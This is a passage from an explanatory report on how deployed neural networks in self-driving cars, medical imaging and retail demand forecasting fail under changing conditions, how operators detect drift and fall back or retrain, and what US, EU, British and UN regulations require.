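**Tariffs.** Evidence from later disruptions is less specific. When American tariffs on Chinese goods rose above 100% in April 2025 and fell again in May, importers first rushed their orders and then delayed them. Like panic buying, this could lead a neural network to order too much. But companies that report losses from that period usually blame the tariffs and rarely disclose which software placed the orders or how far off its forecasts were.

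A medicine shortage could instead make a model underestimate demand. In September 2024 Hurricane Helene flooded a Baxter factory in North Carolina that made about 60% of the intravenous fluids used in American hospitals. Hospitals rationed their fluids and postponed some operations. A model retrained on their consumption during those weeks would have learned that they needed less fluid, even though the shortage was the reason they used less. Accounts of the shortage attribute it to the flood, not to a neural network. The case shows that a hospital should record why consumption fell before it retrains a model on the data.

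### How the failures arose

| Case | What changed | Where the fault lay | How people noticed | Worst known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, closed freeways | Temporary closures | Recognition or priorities; probably maps too | Waymo's reviews; police and the DMV | None, but workers at risk |
| Waymo, hand signals | Officer hidden from view | Probably no memory of the instruction | A collision | A collision |
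| Waymo, school buses | A software release | New predictions combined with an older rule | Waymo's monitoring; schools | None, but children at risk |
| Waymo, flooding | Deep water on a fast road | The response to a detected hazard | One car's encounter with a flood | Stranded cars |
| Waymo, power cut | Many dark traffic lights | Remote-confirmation procedure | Stalled cars in the street | Blocked traffic |
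| Cruise | A person under the car | Misread collision and the rule for pulling over | The crash itself | Serious injury |
| Thai eye screening | Lighting and internet connections | Quality threshold and referral rule | Nurses; researchers on site | Delays and needless travel |
| Instacart | Panic buying | Model trained on an outdated history | The company's own measure | Missing groceries |

In four of the six driving cases, the trouble came from what the car did after the software had worked correctly. The software detected the flood, the school bus and the police officer, and it handled the dark traffic lights correctly. A developer who measured only a network's detection rate could have reported excellent results in all four cases. This is a strong argument for testing whole systems, including the rules and the remote staff, as well as the networks inside them.

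Rules that were sensible in one situation also did harm in others that their designers had apparently not considered. These included rules to let a bus through, to pull over after a minor crash and to ask for help when unsure. Google's quality threshold had a similar effect in the clinics. When a developer adds a rule to make a network safer, that rule therefore also needs testing under changed conditions.

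After two of Waymo's repairs, the same kinds of failure happened again, on freeways and around school buses. One reason may be that the easiest way to check a repair is to replay the recorded incidents with the new software. Like testing a network on its training images, this shows only that the software can handle those incidents, and the next freeway closure will be in a different place with the cones laid out differently. Restrictions on where the cars may drive are cruder but easier to trust, because a car that stays off the freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane.

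### Missing denominators and unreported cases

The failure rate behind Waymo's 24 freeway entries depends on how many closures its cars encountered, which Waymo hasn't published. The rate would be one in 1,000 if they encountered 24,000 closures in the same months, but one in 20 if they encountered 480. The number of closures encountered would be the most useful single figure for judging the problem. Similarly, the school bus citations are public, but the number of times a car stopped and waited properly is not.

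The public record also omits failures that people prevented. Remote staff may have turned some cars away from closures, and human specialists may have corrected the same mistake in test cars before any passenger was on board. If such interventions are common, the software is worse than the public record suggests, although the complete system, including the people, may be no worse.

Other failures go unreported. A car that passes a stopped school bus on a street without cameras gets no citation, and the video from Interstate 280 exists only because another driver was filming. Missed diagnoses and bad stock orders are even less likely to become public.

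For this reason, the number of cases from each sector is a poor measure of its reliability. Six of the eight cases in the table come from driving, and five of those come from Waymo, which runs a large fleet on public streets and has to file public recall reports. A hospital network with no public failures may be more reliable than Waymo's cars, or it may have made mistakes on scans that nobody has reviewed since.

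## Detecting failures, falling back and retraining

Most mistakes by deployed networks never become public, so the hospital, retailer or car company running the network has to look for them itself. It can monitor the network's inputs, its outputs, and the outcomes that later show whether those outputs were right. Inputs and outputs are available immediately but are only indirect evidence of accuracy. Measuring accuracy directly requires outcomes, which can take years to arrive.

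### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

To monitor inputs, the operator keeps a sample of the training data and compares recent data with it. For a single number, such as a product's daily sales, a common method is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of each sample that lies below each possible value and finds the largest difference. An X-ray has too many pixels for this, so software first compresses each image into a shorter list of numbers. It then shuffles the old and new images together, splits them at random many times, and counts how often the two random groups differ as much as the original samples. If fewer than 5% of the splits do, chance is an unlikely explanation and the software raises an alarm. At that threshold, a weekly check raises two or three false alarms a year even if nothing has changed.

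Monitoring outputs means tracking how many cases the network flags and how confident it is. At a site that reads 20,000 mammograms a year, or about 385 a week, the network might normally flag 50 a week. If an equipment upgrade triples the number flagged, as happened with the stored Scottish mammograms, staff will notice within days.

Staff would not notice a fall in sensitivity by counting flags. If five in every 1,000 scans show cancer, a network whose sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% flags 4 cancers per 1,000 scans instead of 4.5. The site's total would fall from about 130 flags per 1,000 scans to 129.5, a change far smaller than the ordinary variation from week to week. Staff could detect the fall in sensitivity only from outcomes, such as biopsy results and later diagnoses.

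### When alarms and accuracy disagree

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, showed that an input monitor can raise alarms about changes that have no effect on a model's predictions. The chest X-ray networks they tested summarise each image as 1,024 numbers, which a final layer combines into a score for each disease. Some changes to these numbers cancel out in the final layer and leave every score the same. When the researchers made six such changes, a monitor that tracked the 1,024 numbers raised an alarm every time, while one that tracked the scores never did.

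In a second experiment, with two other networks, they shifted the scores themselves. The larger shifts made the networks' probabilities less accurate, and the score monitor detected all of these shifts while the summary monitor detected none. The researchers also altered images with ordinary changes such as blurring or darkening. The summary monitor raised an alarm in 97% of these tests and the score monitor in 52%, but calibration had improved in 22 of the 60 tests.

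Real hospital data show a similar mismatch between detected drift and measured performance. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken in a Canadian hospital system before and after COVID-19 arrived. Their monitor detected the change after some delay, but the network's average AUC over 14 findings barely changed. An average can hide a drop for one disease, and in their simulations the scores for individual diseases changed more than the averages did.

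The number of images also matters. In another simulation, Kore and colleagues raised the share of male patients by up to 50%. The monitor never detected the change with 500 images in each group, but with 4,000 it detected the change once the increase reached 40%. A site that takes 20,000 images a year would need ten weeks to collect 4,000.

Retailers have the opposite problem, because with millions of records even a trivial difference is statistically significant. Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues (2022), in *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples*, monitored three of IBM's sales-forecasting models for up to four weeks. Every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test they reported was highly significant, yet forecast errors stayed stable. In the largest dataset, a gap of 0.05 percentage points between the cumulative distribution curves was significant. A retailer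 should base its alerts on the size of the change rather than its statistical significance.

Input monitoring can also miss a real fall in accuracy. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) points out that methods that look only at inputs cannot detect concept drift if the inputs stay the same, as when a health service changes its definition of a disease. In *CheXstray* (2022), however, a score that combined image appearance, scanner records and network outputs broadly followed the measured accuracy of a chest X-ray network under simulated drift. After an input alarm, it is sensible to have doctors label some recent cases and measure accuracy on them before retraining, because retraining a network that had nothing wrong with it could make it worse.

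### Confidence scores on unfamiliar data

Developers use uncertainty scores to identify individual scans that the network may get wrong, which batch comparisons cannot do. The simplest score is the network's confidence in its prediction. Another is the level of disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same task.

Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, tested an ensemble of five networks. The ensemble's predicted probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 1.4 percentage points on images from the dataset used for training, and by 19 points on images from another dataset. The researchers had set a limit on disagreement between the networks that should have let about half of the images through. Only 20.5% of the images from the other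 dataset passed, and after a further check on the probabilities, 84% went to a radiologist.

The ensemble recommended no biopsy for only six of the 614 outside images, and none of the six showed cancer, so in that sense the safeguard worked. But six images are too few to show that such recommendations are safe, and a hospital that had bought the software to save radiologists' time would have saved very little.

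Calibration often worsens on shifted data, and many researchers don't check it. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) found that only 19 of 78 studies reported calibration. Among those, the median calibration error was 8 points on familiar data and 17 points on shifted data. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, including mammography and chest X-rays. Ensembles built from large pretrained networks were the best calibrated overall. Improving calibration on shifted data often made it worse on familiar data, so a hospital has to decide which matters more.

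Other software is designed to recognise inputs unlike the training data. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results for OpenMax, an older method, on a network trained to recognise ten kinds of object. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar image, OpenMax correctly identified which was which 89% of the time on average. At a threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly, it misclassified 34% of the other. This error rate was 23% when the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits, but 48% when they were photographs of other everyday objects. X-rays from a new scanner are more like the second case, because they closely resemble those from the old scanner.

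An imperfect detector can still help estimate how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose it flags 90% of unfamiliar images and 5% of familiar ones, and this week it flags 14% of all images. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues use a standard correction, which here gives an estimate of (14 − 5) / (90 − 5), or about 10.6% unfamiliar images. The correction assumes that the detector works as well on this week's unfamiliar images as on those used to test it.

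### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a list of possible answers and guarantees how often the list contains the right one. A developer takes perhaps 1,000 labelled cases and records the probability the network gave to the correct diagnosis in each. Suppose that probability was at least 15% in 90% of the cases. For each new scan, the software lists every diagnosis the network rates at 15% or more. About 90% of the lists will contain the correct diagnosis, even if the network is poor, as long as new cases come from the same pool as the 1,000. Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, notes that a poor network tends to produce uninformative lists.

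The 90% is an average over all patients, so it can hide poor results for an unusual minority. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) tested the standard method on a set of images, a tenth of which were corrupted. The method met its 90% target overall but fell short on the images that the network was likely to get wrong.

Distribution shift removes even the average guarantee. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows the guarantee failing on tissue images from a different source, and also when only the frequency of each diagnosis changed. A hospital that knows the new frequencies can correct for them by reweighting the labelled cases.

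In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), models for chronic kidney disease, including simple statistical ones, produced lists of possible answers that were meant to contain the right one for 90% of patients. The lists did so for up to 97% of patients in the original dataset but only 22% to 25% in another. For two of the models, nearly every list in the second dataset had just one entry, so the answers looked precise although most were wrong. The paper recommends tracking the percentage of lists that contain the right answer as an immediate warning of shift. But calculating it requires knowing the right answers, so in diagnosis it is delayed like any other measure of accuracy.

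### How long a fall in accuracy goes unnoticed

Suppose the sensitivity of a breast-screening network falls from 90% to 80%. The hospital can check this by counting how many confirmed cancers the network flagged. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it needs this many cancers:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 86

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. At five cancers per 1,000 scans, the hospital has to screen about 17,000 women, which takes ten months at a site that reads 20,000 scans a year. In that time the network misses about nine cancers that it would previously have flagged.

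Even ten months is optimistic, because a cancer that both the network and the radiologist missed may not come to light for a year or two. When the network flags a cancer, a biopsy can confirm it within weeks. Early counts therefore include most of the network's successes and few of its failures, which makes its sensitivity look too high.

The same kind of calculation gives very different delays elsewhere. For driving, the table uses Waymo's rate of 183 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles and its spring 2026 pace of about 17 million miles a month. The near misses in the table are hypothetical events, assumed to be 100 times as common as injury crashes.

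| Change to detect | Data needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% | 86 cancers, or 17,000 scans | Ten months, plus follow-up |
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 85% | 316 cancers, or 63,000 scans | Just over three years, plus follow-up |
| Share of ordered groceries found on the shelf falls from 90% to 80% | 86 ordered items | Minutes in a busy shop |
| Injury crashes double | About 15 million miles | Just under a month |
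| Near misses double | About 150,000 miles | About six hours |

Hospitals can shorten the wait by pooling their results. Ten such sites would collect 86 cancers in a month. But if the network has deteriorated at only one of them, the pooled sensitivity falls from 90% to 89%, which is much harder to detect.

Driving companies can use near misses to detect safety problems quickly, provided near misses rise and fall with crashes. If a company counts hard braking, an update that makes the cars brake too late could reduce the count while making crashes more likely. A company also has to decide in advance what to count. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes without hitting anything, so a monitor that detected only close encounters with other vehicles could have missed this.

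### Drift in demand forecasts

Because sales data arrive daily, retailers can monitor forecast errors directly. *DriftGuard* (Alam, Rahman and Sadeqa, 2026) combines four detectors and raises an alarm when at least three agree. One detector runs statistical tests on the inputs, and the other three look for different patterns in the forecast errors. The system caught 97.8% of changes after an average of 4.2 days, with a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. The simplest error detector, used alone, caught 92% and took 12 days.

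Alam and colleagues created these changes by altering Walmart's sales records, for example by cutting demand for some products by 20% overnight. Real changes are often more gradual, and nobody knows exactly when they began. The researchers estimate that their false-alarm rate would cause about one unnecessary retraining a month, which fits a single daily check of the whole system. If each of the 30,490 sales series had its own daily check with the same false-alarm rate, the checks would produce nearly 1,000 false alarms a day. The reported return of up to 417 times the computing cost comes from a formula for inventory costs, and no retailer has measured it.

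Stockouts complicate this kind of monitoring, because a forecast can look too high when the product has sold out. *Deep Learning based Forecasting* (Kunz, Birr and colleagues, 2023) describes a partial solution used by the European fashion retailer Zalando. When the larger sizes of a shirt sell out, Zalando estimates total demand from sales of the other sizes. If those sizes normally make up 60% of sales and 60 shirts sell, it estimates demand at 100. Zalando trains its network on these estimates but leaves them out when it measures accuracy.

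### What happens after an alarm

Hodge and colleagues recommend deciding before deployment how to respond to each alarm, including what to do immediately and how to repair the fault. The immediate response is usually a fallback. Its capacity matters as much as its quality because many cases need it at once when conditions change. The thyroid software sent most of the outside images to radiologists, and San Francisco's power cut overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff.

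Suppose each of 1,000 driverless cars requests help once an hour and each request takes a minute to handle. About 17 people can keep up if the requests arrive evenly. If an emergency makes every car request help every five minutes, the company needs 200 people.

A car that can't get help in time can stop, but stopping is dangerous in some places. A driver travelling at 65 mph needs roughly 100 metres to stop, so a car standing in a freeway lane just beyond a bend could be hit. Stopping on a railway crossing, in rising water or in front of a fire engine is also dangerous. After the Cruise crash, though, staying still would have been much safer than pulling over. So choosing the right fallback depends on the car's perception of its surroundings, which may be what has failed.

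In diagnosis, the usual fallback is for a doctor to read the scan without the network's help. That works well for routine screening if enough doctors are available. But if a hospital uses a network to move suspected strokes up the reading list, any scan the network can't process should also move up, because leaving it in the ordinary queue could delay urgent treatment.

Halting automatic stock orders would create a shortage, which matters little for phone cases but could be dangerous for insulin. A simple ordering rule is a better fallback. In ten weeks of Zalando's data from 2022, a forecast that repeated the previous week's demand had an average error about a third higher than the neural network's, and nearly 80% higher during the end-of-season sale. The simple rule is therefore good enough for most weeks, but a planner should step in around promotions.

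### Whether people catch the errors

These fallbacks often depend on people noticing that the software is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. No patient's treatment depended on the answers, so the radiologists may have been less careful than at work.

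People can also give a network too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that showing radiologists an AI system's predictions did not improve their average performance. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. The researchers concluded that assigning each case to either the AI or a radiologist is usually better than having a radiologist use the AI's prediction. The MASAI trial, in which radiologists with AI support found more cancers, suggests this conclusion doesn't apply to every task or way of presenting the results.

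Drivers supervising an automated car can fail to prevent a crash even when they are watching the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 76 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After about half an hour, the car ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large bag, which the automated car did not avoid. Twenty-one drivers crashed while looking straight at the obstacle. Instructions about the system's limits and reminders to watch the road did not prevent these crashes, probably because many drivers expected the car to keep responding as it had before.

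Stock planners tend to intervene too often. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Large adjustments usually improved accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Planners were also wrong more often when they raised a forecast than when they lowered it. A company could therefore ask planners to skip small adjustments and concentrate on events missing from the software's data.

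### Retraining and its risks

If accuracy really has fallen, the lasting remedy is often to retrain the network on recent data. Kunz and colleagues found that weekly retraining gave Zalando the best accuracy. But retraining does not always restore accuracy fully. After the most severe artificial changes in *DriftGuard*, the average forecast error rose from 4.8% to 21.7%, and retraining reduced it only to 9.8%.

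**Temporary disruptions.** Suppose demand for a product is 100 units a day, triples for 30 days and then returns to normal. A network retrained on 90 days that include the surge, and that learned only the average, would forecast 167 units a day. Retraining on a shorter history makes the forecast worse just after a temporary surge but better if the change is permanent, and it may not be clear at the time whether the change will last.

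A retailer can instead leave the network unchanged and correct its forecasts. Lei, Ma and Jackson (2026), in *A Predict-then-Correct Loop*, trained a small second model to make these corrections using five to seven days of sales, supplemented by data from similar products. It reduced the average error by 9.5%. The corrected forecast can range only from zero to three times the original, which limits the damage from a bad week of data.

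A deployed network can shape the data used to train its successor. Zalando uses its forecasts to set discounts, which change the sales on which it trains the next version. In diagnosis, a hospital may biopsy only the patients whom the network or a doctor flags. If it records everyone else as healthy, the next version is trained to classify the missed cancers as normal. With no missed cancers on record, the measured sensitivity would also be 100%. When doctors accept the network's wrong suggestions, those errors also enter the training data, because the doctors' reports become labels.

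To find some of the cancers the network missed, the hospital can have doctors examine a random sample of unflagged scans without seeing the network's output. If the network has 80% sensitivity and there are five cancers per 1,000 scans, it misses one cancer per 1,000 scans, so doctors would have to examine about 10,000 unflagged scans to find ten, even if they missed none themselves.

Some systems generate their own labels instead of waiting for them. In *Continual Test-Time learning in Supply Chain*, Hao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) adapt models that predict late deliveries by treating the majority answer of slightly altered copies as correct. But if most copies make the same mistake, training reinforces it, and the retrained model then generates the next round of labels. Hao and colleagues therefore advise rejecting any update that makes the model perform worse on a separate set of test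 cases.

An update can make a network more accurate overall and still introduce new errors. Suppose the old version misreads 10% of scans, the new version misreads 8%, and both misread the same 5%. The update corrects errors on 5% of scans but adds errors on another 3%. Doctors who have learned where the old version fails have no experience of these new errors. In experiments reported in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues found that a more accurate update could make people and software perform worse together, because it failed in cases where people had learned to trust the old version.

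Before switching, an operator can run both versions on the same live cases while acting only on the old one's output, and have experts examine the cases where the versions disagree. In the example, that happens on at least 8% of scans, so the experts would examine at least 80 per 1,000. For a car, this comparison has the same weakness as any open-loop test, because the new version's decisions don't affect what happens next. A driving company also needs closed-loop simulation and a gradual release, starting with a few cars, and must keep the old version ready in case the new one fails.

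## What regulators and standards require

Hospitals and car companies mostly decide for themselves how to monitor a network and when to switch it off, but regulators set some minimum conditions, which vary a great deal between sectors. In the United States, a company has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a network for reading mammograms. Companies that run driverless cars don't need federal approval for their driving software, and retailers don't have to tell anyone that they use a network to order stock.

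The table shows the position in December 2026.

| | Diagnosis | Driving | Supply chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What a company must show before release** | US: usually that the device matches an earlier one. EU: clinical evidence, which an outside certifier usually checks | US: the maker certifies its own cars; California also requires permits. UN rules: an audited safety case | Nothing for most goods; medicine distributors need a licence |
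| **What it must report afterwards** | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | Crashes and safety defects | Whatever its contracts require; makers must report some medicine shortages |
| **Who can halt the system** | The hospital, the maker or the regulator | The operator; US regulators through recalls; California through its permits | The company; for a medicine distributor, also the licensing authority |
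| **Numerical threshold** | Device by device | None that binds; the EU suggests a death rate | Only in contracts |

### Diagnosis: comparison with an earlier device

Most AI medical devices reach the American market through a procedure called 510(k). The maker must show that its device has the same intended use as one already on sale, called the "predicate", is as safe and effective, and uses no technology that raises different safety questions. To get clearance for software that flags suspected strokes, for example, a maker might run it on several hundred stored brain scans and show that its sensitivity and specificity match those of an earlier stroke detector.

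This saves time when two devices really are alike, but it makes the older device the standard. If reviewers accept a sensitivity two percentage points below the predicate's as equivalent, given the margin of error, and compare each device only with the one before, sensitivity could fall by ten points over five generations without any single comparison looking bad. Reviewers can prevent this by also comparing new devices with earlier predicates. The procedure also rarely requires a prospective trial, which helps explain why Lunde could link so few of the 1,357 authorised AI devices to one.

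A new kind of device has no predicate and needs evidence of its own. One example is IDx-DR, the first network to screen for diabetic retinopathy without a doctor reading the image. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that enrolled 900 patients at primary care clinics, with targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity set in advance. The network achieved 87.2% and 90.7%, and the FDA authorised it the same year. The targets applied only to that trial, and the FDA has no general minimum sensitivity or specificity for diagnostic networks. A general minimum would make little sense, because missing a stroke has very different consequences from missing early retinal damage.

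### Updates that the FDA authorises in advance

A maker normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining can be such a change, so a maker may find it easier to leave a deteriorating network as it is. Predetermined change control plans reduce this problem. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) explains that the FDA authorises the planned changes along with the first marketing application, so the maker can make them later without submitting another application.

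The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. For example, the maker of a chest X-ray network might plan to support new brands of scanner. It could promise to test each update on 1,000 new images from every brand and to release it only if sensitivity fell by no more than one percentage point for any brand. The maker could then release an update the day after it passed.

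The FDA's reviewers would have to ask whether such a test could detect the fall it is meant to rule out. If only 100 of the 1,000 images showed disease, one percentage point of sensitivity would be a single patient. They should also ask about new errors, since an updated network can have the same sensitivity but miss different patients. The plan covers only the maker's changes to the network. If a hospital upgraded its scanners and the network started flagging three times as many images, that would not breach the plan.

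### Monitoring devices in American hospitals

Once a medical device is on sale, its maker has to report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, usually within 30 days, as well as malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Hospitals have to report deaths and serious injuries too. This reporting depends on somebody noticing the event, and the rules don't generally require anyone to measure a network's sensitivity in use.

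On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked hospitals, companies and the public how they evaluate the performance of AI medical devices in use. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that developers evaluate many of these devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which cannot predict how a device will behave as conditions change. The questions cover what people measure, where they get the data, what prompts further investigation, and how users' habits affect performance. The FDA was most interested in methods that clinics already use at scale. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The request created no new duties, and the FDA stressed that it was neither draft nor final guidance.

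It isn't clear that the FDA could impose monitoring on every AI device already on sale. Newberger (2025), in *Request for Comments*, a post on a blog about FDA law, asked what legal authority the agency would have, and argued that special duties for AI devices would require a change in the statute. The FDA can currently order surveillance of only certain moderate- and high-risk devices, including those whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. A stroke detector might qualify, but software that measures bone age probably would not. Newberger also wants the same post-market obligations for all types of device, with different methods where necessary. The principle is fair, but the methods would have to differ a lot, because a scanner update can stop an AI device from working and has no effect on a hip implant.

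The FDA's next step, a way of evaluating AI devices in real use, was still at an early stage in November 2026. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), the agency has contracted ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, to help develop it. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said it was looking for hospitals to take part but gave no timetable. ECRI has also expanded its network for reporting device problems to cover AI and has begun to receive reports. If the participating hospitals record how many scans each device reads, the project could provide failure rates, which incident reports alone cannot.

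The FDA can order a recall if it finds a reasonable probability that a device will cause serious harm or death, though makers usually recall devices themselves. A hospital can stop using a device within minutes if someone has the authority to do so. Schabacker advised hospitals to decide who has that authority before they introduce a tool. A radiologist can ignore one wrong flag, but someone must also be able to suspend the software for a whole department and decide when to bring it back.

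### European and British rules for devices

In the European Union, software that supports a diagnosis usually needs a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that governments authorise to check devices. The maker must supply a clinical evaluation, monitor the device's performance after sale and report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. Great Britain introduced similar deadlines and stronger monitoring duties in June 2025, and also accepts devices with EU certificates. National regulators can restrict or withdraw a device, but none of these rules sets a minimum sensitivity.

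In *Sharp focus*, Harvey (2026) observes that Britain, the EU and the United States all shifted more of their oversight of medical AI to its real-world use during 2026, and warns that this will help only if someone enforces and pays for the monitoring. Monitoring could be expensive, since finding even ten missed cancers can take about 10,000 extra readings.

### Accuracy and robustness under the EU AI Act

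The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include most AI medical devices that need an outside certifier. The European Commission's *Article 15* sets out the duties most relevant to reliability. A high-risk system must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout its life. The maker must state the system's accuracy and the method used to measure it in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example by having a backup. If it keeps learning after sale, the maker must limit feedback loops, such as when a network learns to label missed cancers as healthy because nobody biopsied them.

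Article 15 sets no numerical threshold for accuracy. The declared accuracy could still give a hospital grounds for complaint if it measured 80% sensitivity where the maker had declared 90%. But the maker may have honestly measured 90% on other patients. It is unclear whether "consistently" means the same accuracy at every hospital or only the same average from year to year. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. The Commission has to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy, and technical standards should eventually provide some of the detail.

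Those standards are late, which is one reason Article 15 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it, and the change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

| High-risk systems | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists separately, such as critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
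| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Even then, a model of device already on the market is exempt from the new duties until its maker significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. The exemption gives makers a reason to launch before the deadline and to avoid redesigning afterwards. It could also discourage the updates that a drifting network needs, because it is unclear when retraining counts as a significant design change.

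The EU AI Act's requirements still apply directly to medical devices, according to *Artificial intelligence* by Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, but this may change. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify which duties can be limited because device law already provides equal protection. A separate proposal of December 2025 would go further and make device law the main framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).

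The Act mostly does not apply to driverless cars, because it lists motor vehicles among the products covered by their own legislation. That legislation is supposed to incorporate equivalents of Article 15 later.

### Driving: self-certification, recalls and permits

American car makers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. These standards cover features such as brakes, airbags and lights, but none of them tests whether software can drive. NHTSA therefore acts mainly after release. Its crash-reporting order requires companies to report serious crashes of automated cars within five days and many lesser ones monthly. The order doesn't cover a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything.

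Such an incident can still reveal a safety defect. A company that decides it has found one must notify NHTSA within five working days and provide a free remedy. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall, but the process can take months, and the agency cannot suspend a company's driving permit because no federal permit exists.

In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test self-driving cars with a safety driver, another to test them without one, and a third to deploy them. To carry paying passengers, it also needs permission from the state's utilities commission. The company has to describe the cars' operational design domain and certify that they can obey traffic law within it, but the state sets no maximum crash rate. The DMV can restrict a permit immediately, as it did when it banned Waymo from freeways.

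A California law in effect since July 2026 also lets police send a company a notice when one of its autonomous cars breaks a traffic rule. If emergency officials ask a company to keep its cars out of an area, the company must direct the cars away within two minutes. This could stop cars from following one another into the same closure.

### The new UN rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted the first international rules for driverless cars, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules have two versions because countries regulate cars in two ways. *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), by AUTOCRYPT, a company that sells vehicle security software, explains that UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Other participating countries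 then recognise that approval. The second version, a Global Technical Regulation, is for countries to write into their own law, including those that rely on self-certification.

Neither version has had much legal effect so far. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month. But the treaty behind No. 185 gives governments six months to object after the UN notifies them, so No. 185 is unlikely to apply anywhere before early 2027. A government can also decline to apply it. The United States supported the rules, but they won't bind American companies unless NHTSA adopts them.

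Under the rules, a manufacturer must have an audited system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life, present a safety case, show that its simulators are credible, record data in the car, and monitor and report performance after release. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) describe the drafts as relying on these measures more than on strict pass/fail tests. This approach suits neural networks, because developers could train a network to pass a fixed test without making it reliable elsewhere. But the outcome then depends heavily on the skill and independence of the people who assess the safety case.

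The draft global regulation requires automated driving systems to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, but nobody has a crash rate for careful drivers alone. Britain proposed that manufacturers explain how they apply the concept, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) mentions two possible approaches.

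One approach is to compare the car with a model of a reference driver. If that driver begins to brake a little over a second after a hazard appears, they need just over 30 metres to stop from 50 km/h. The car must then avoid a child who steps out 40 metres ahead, but might not be faulted for hitting one who steps out 15 metres ahead. The other approach is to assess how the car behaves, such as whether it slows down near parked vans from which a child might emerge. Driving between cones into a work zone would also count as a failure, even if nobody was hurt.

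The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles come closest to setting a numerical requirement. They suggest a target of no more than one death per ten million hours of operation, though makers may justify a different figure. At an average of 25 mph, the target is one death per 250 million miles, well under half the American human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 750 million miles without a death to show that it met the target, nearly three times as far as Waymo had driven by June 2026. No newcomer could drive that far before release.

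### Safety cases and engineering standards

Voluntary standards help companies build a safety case. UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, covers the safety case as a whole. It lists hazards and questions that the safety case should address, but sets no crash rate or test score. It also calls for an independent assessment and for measurements that would show, once the cars are in use, that a claim was wrong. For example, a company that claims its cars stay out of closed lanes could count how many times they enter one per 1,000 closures encountered, a figure missing from Waymo's public record.

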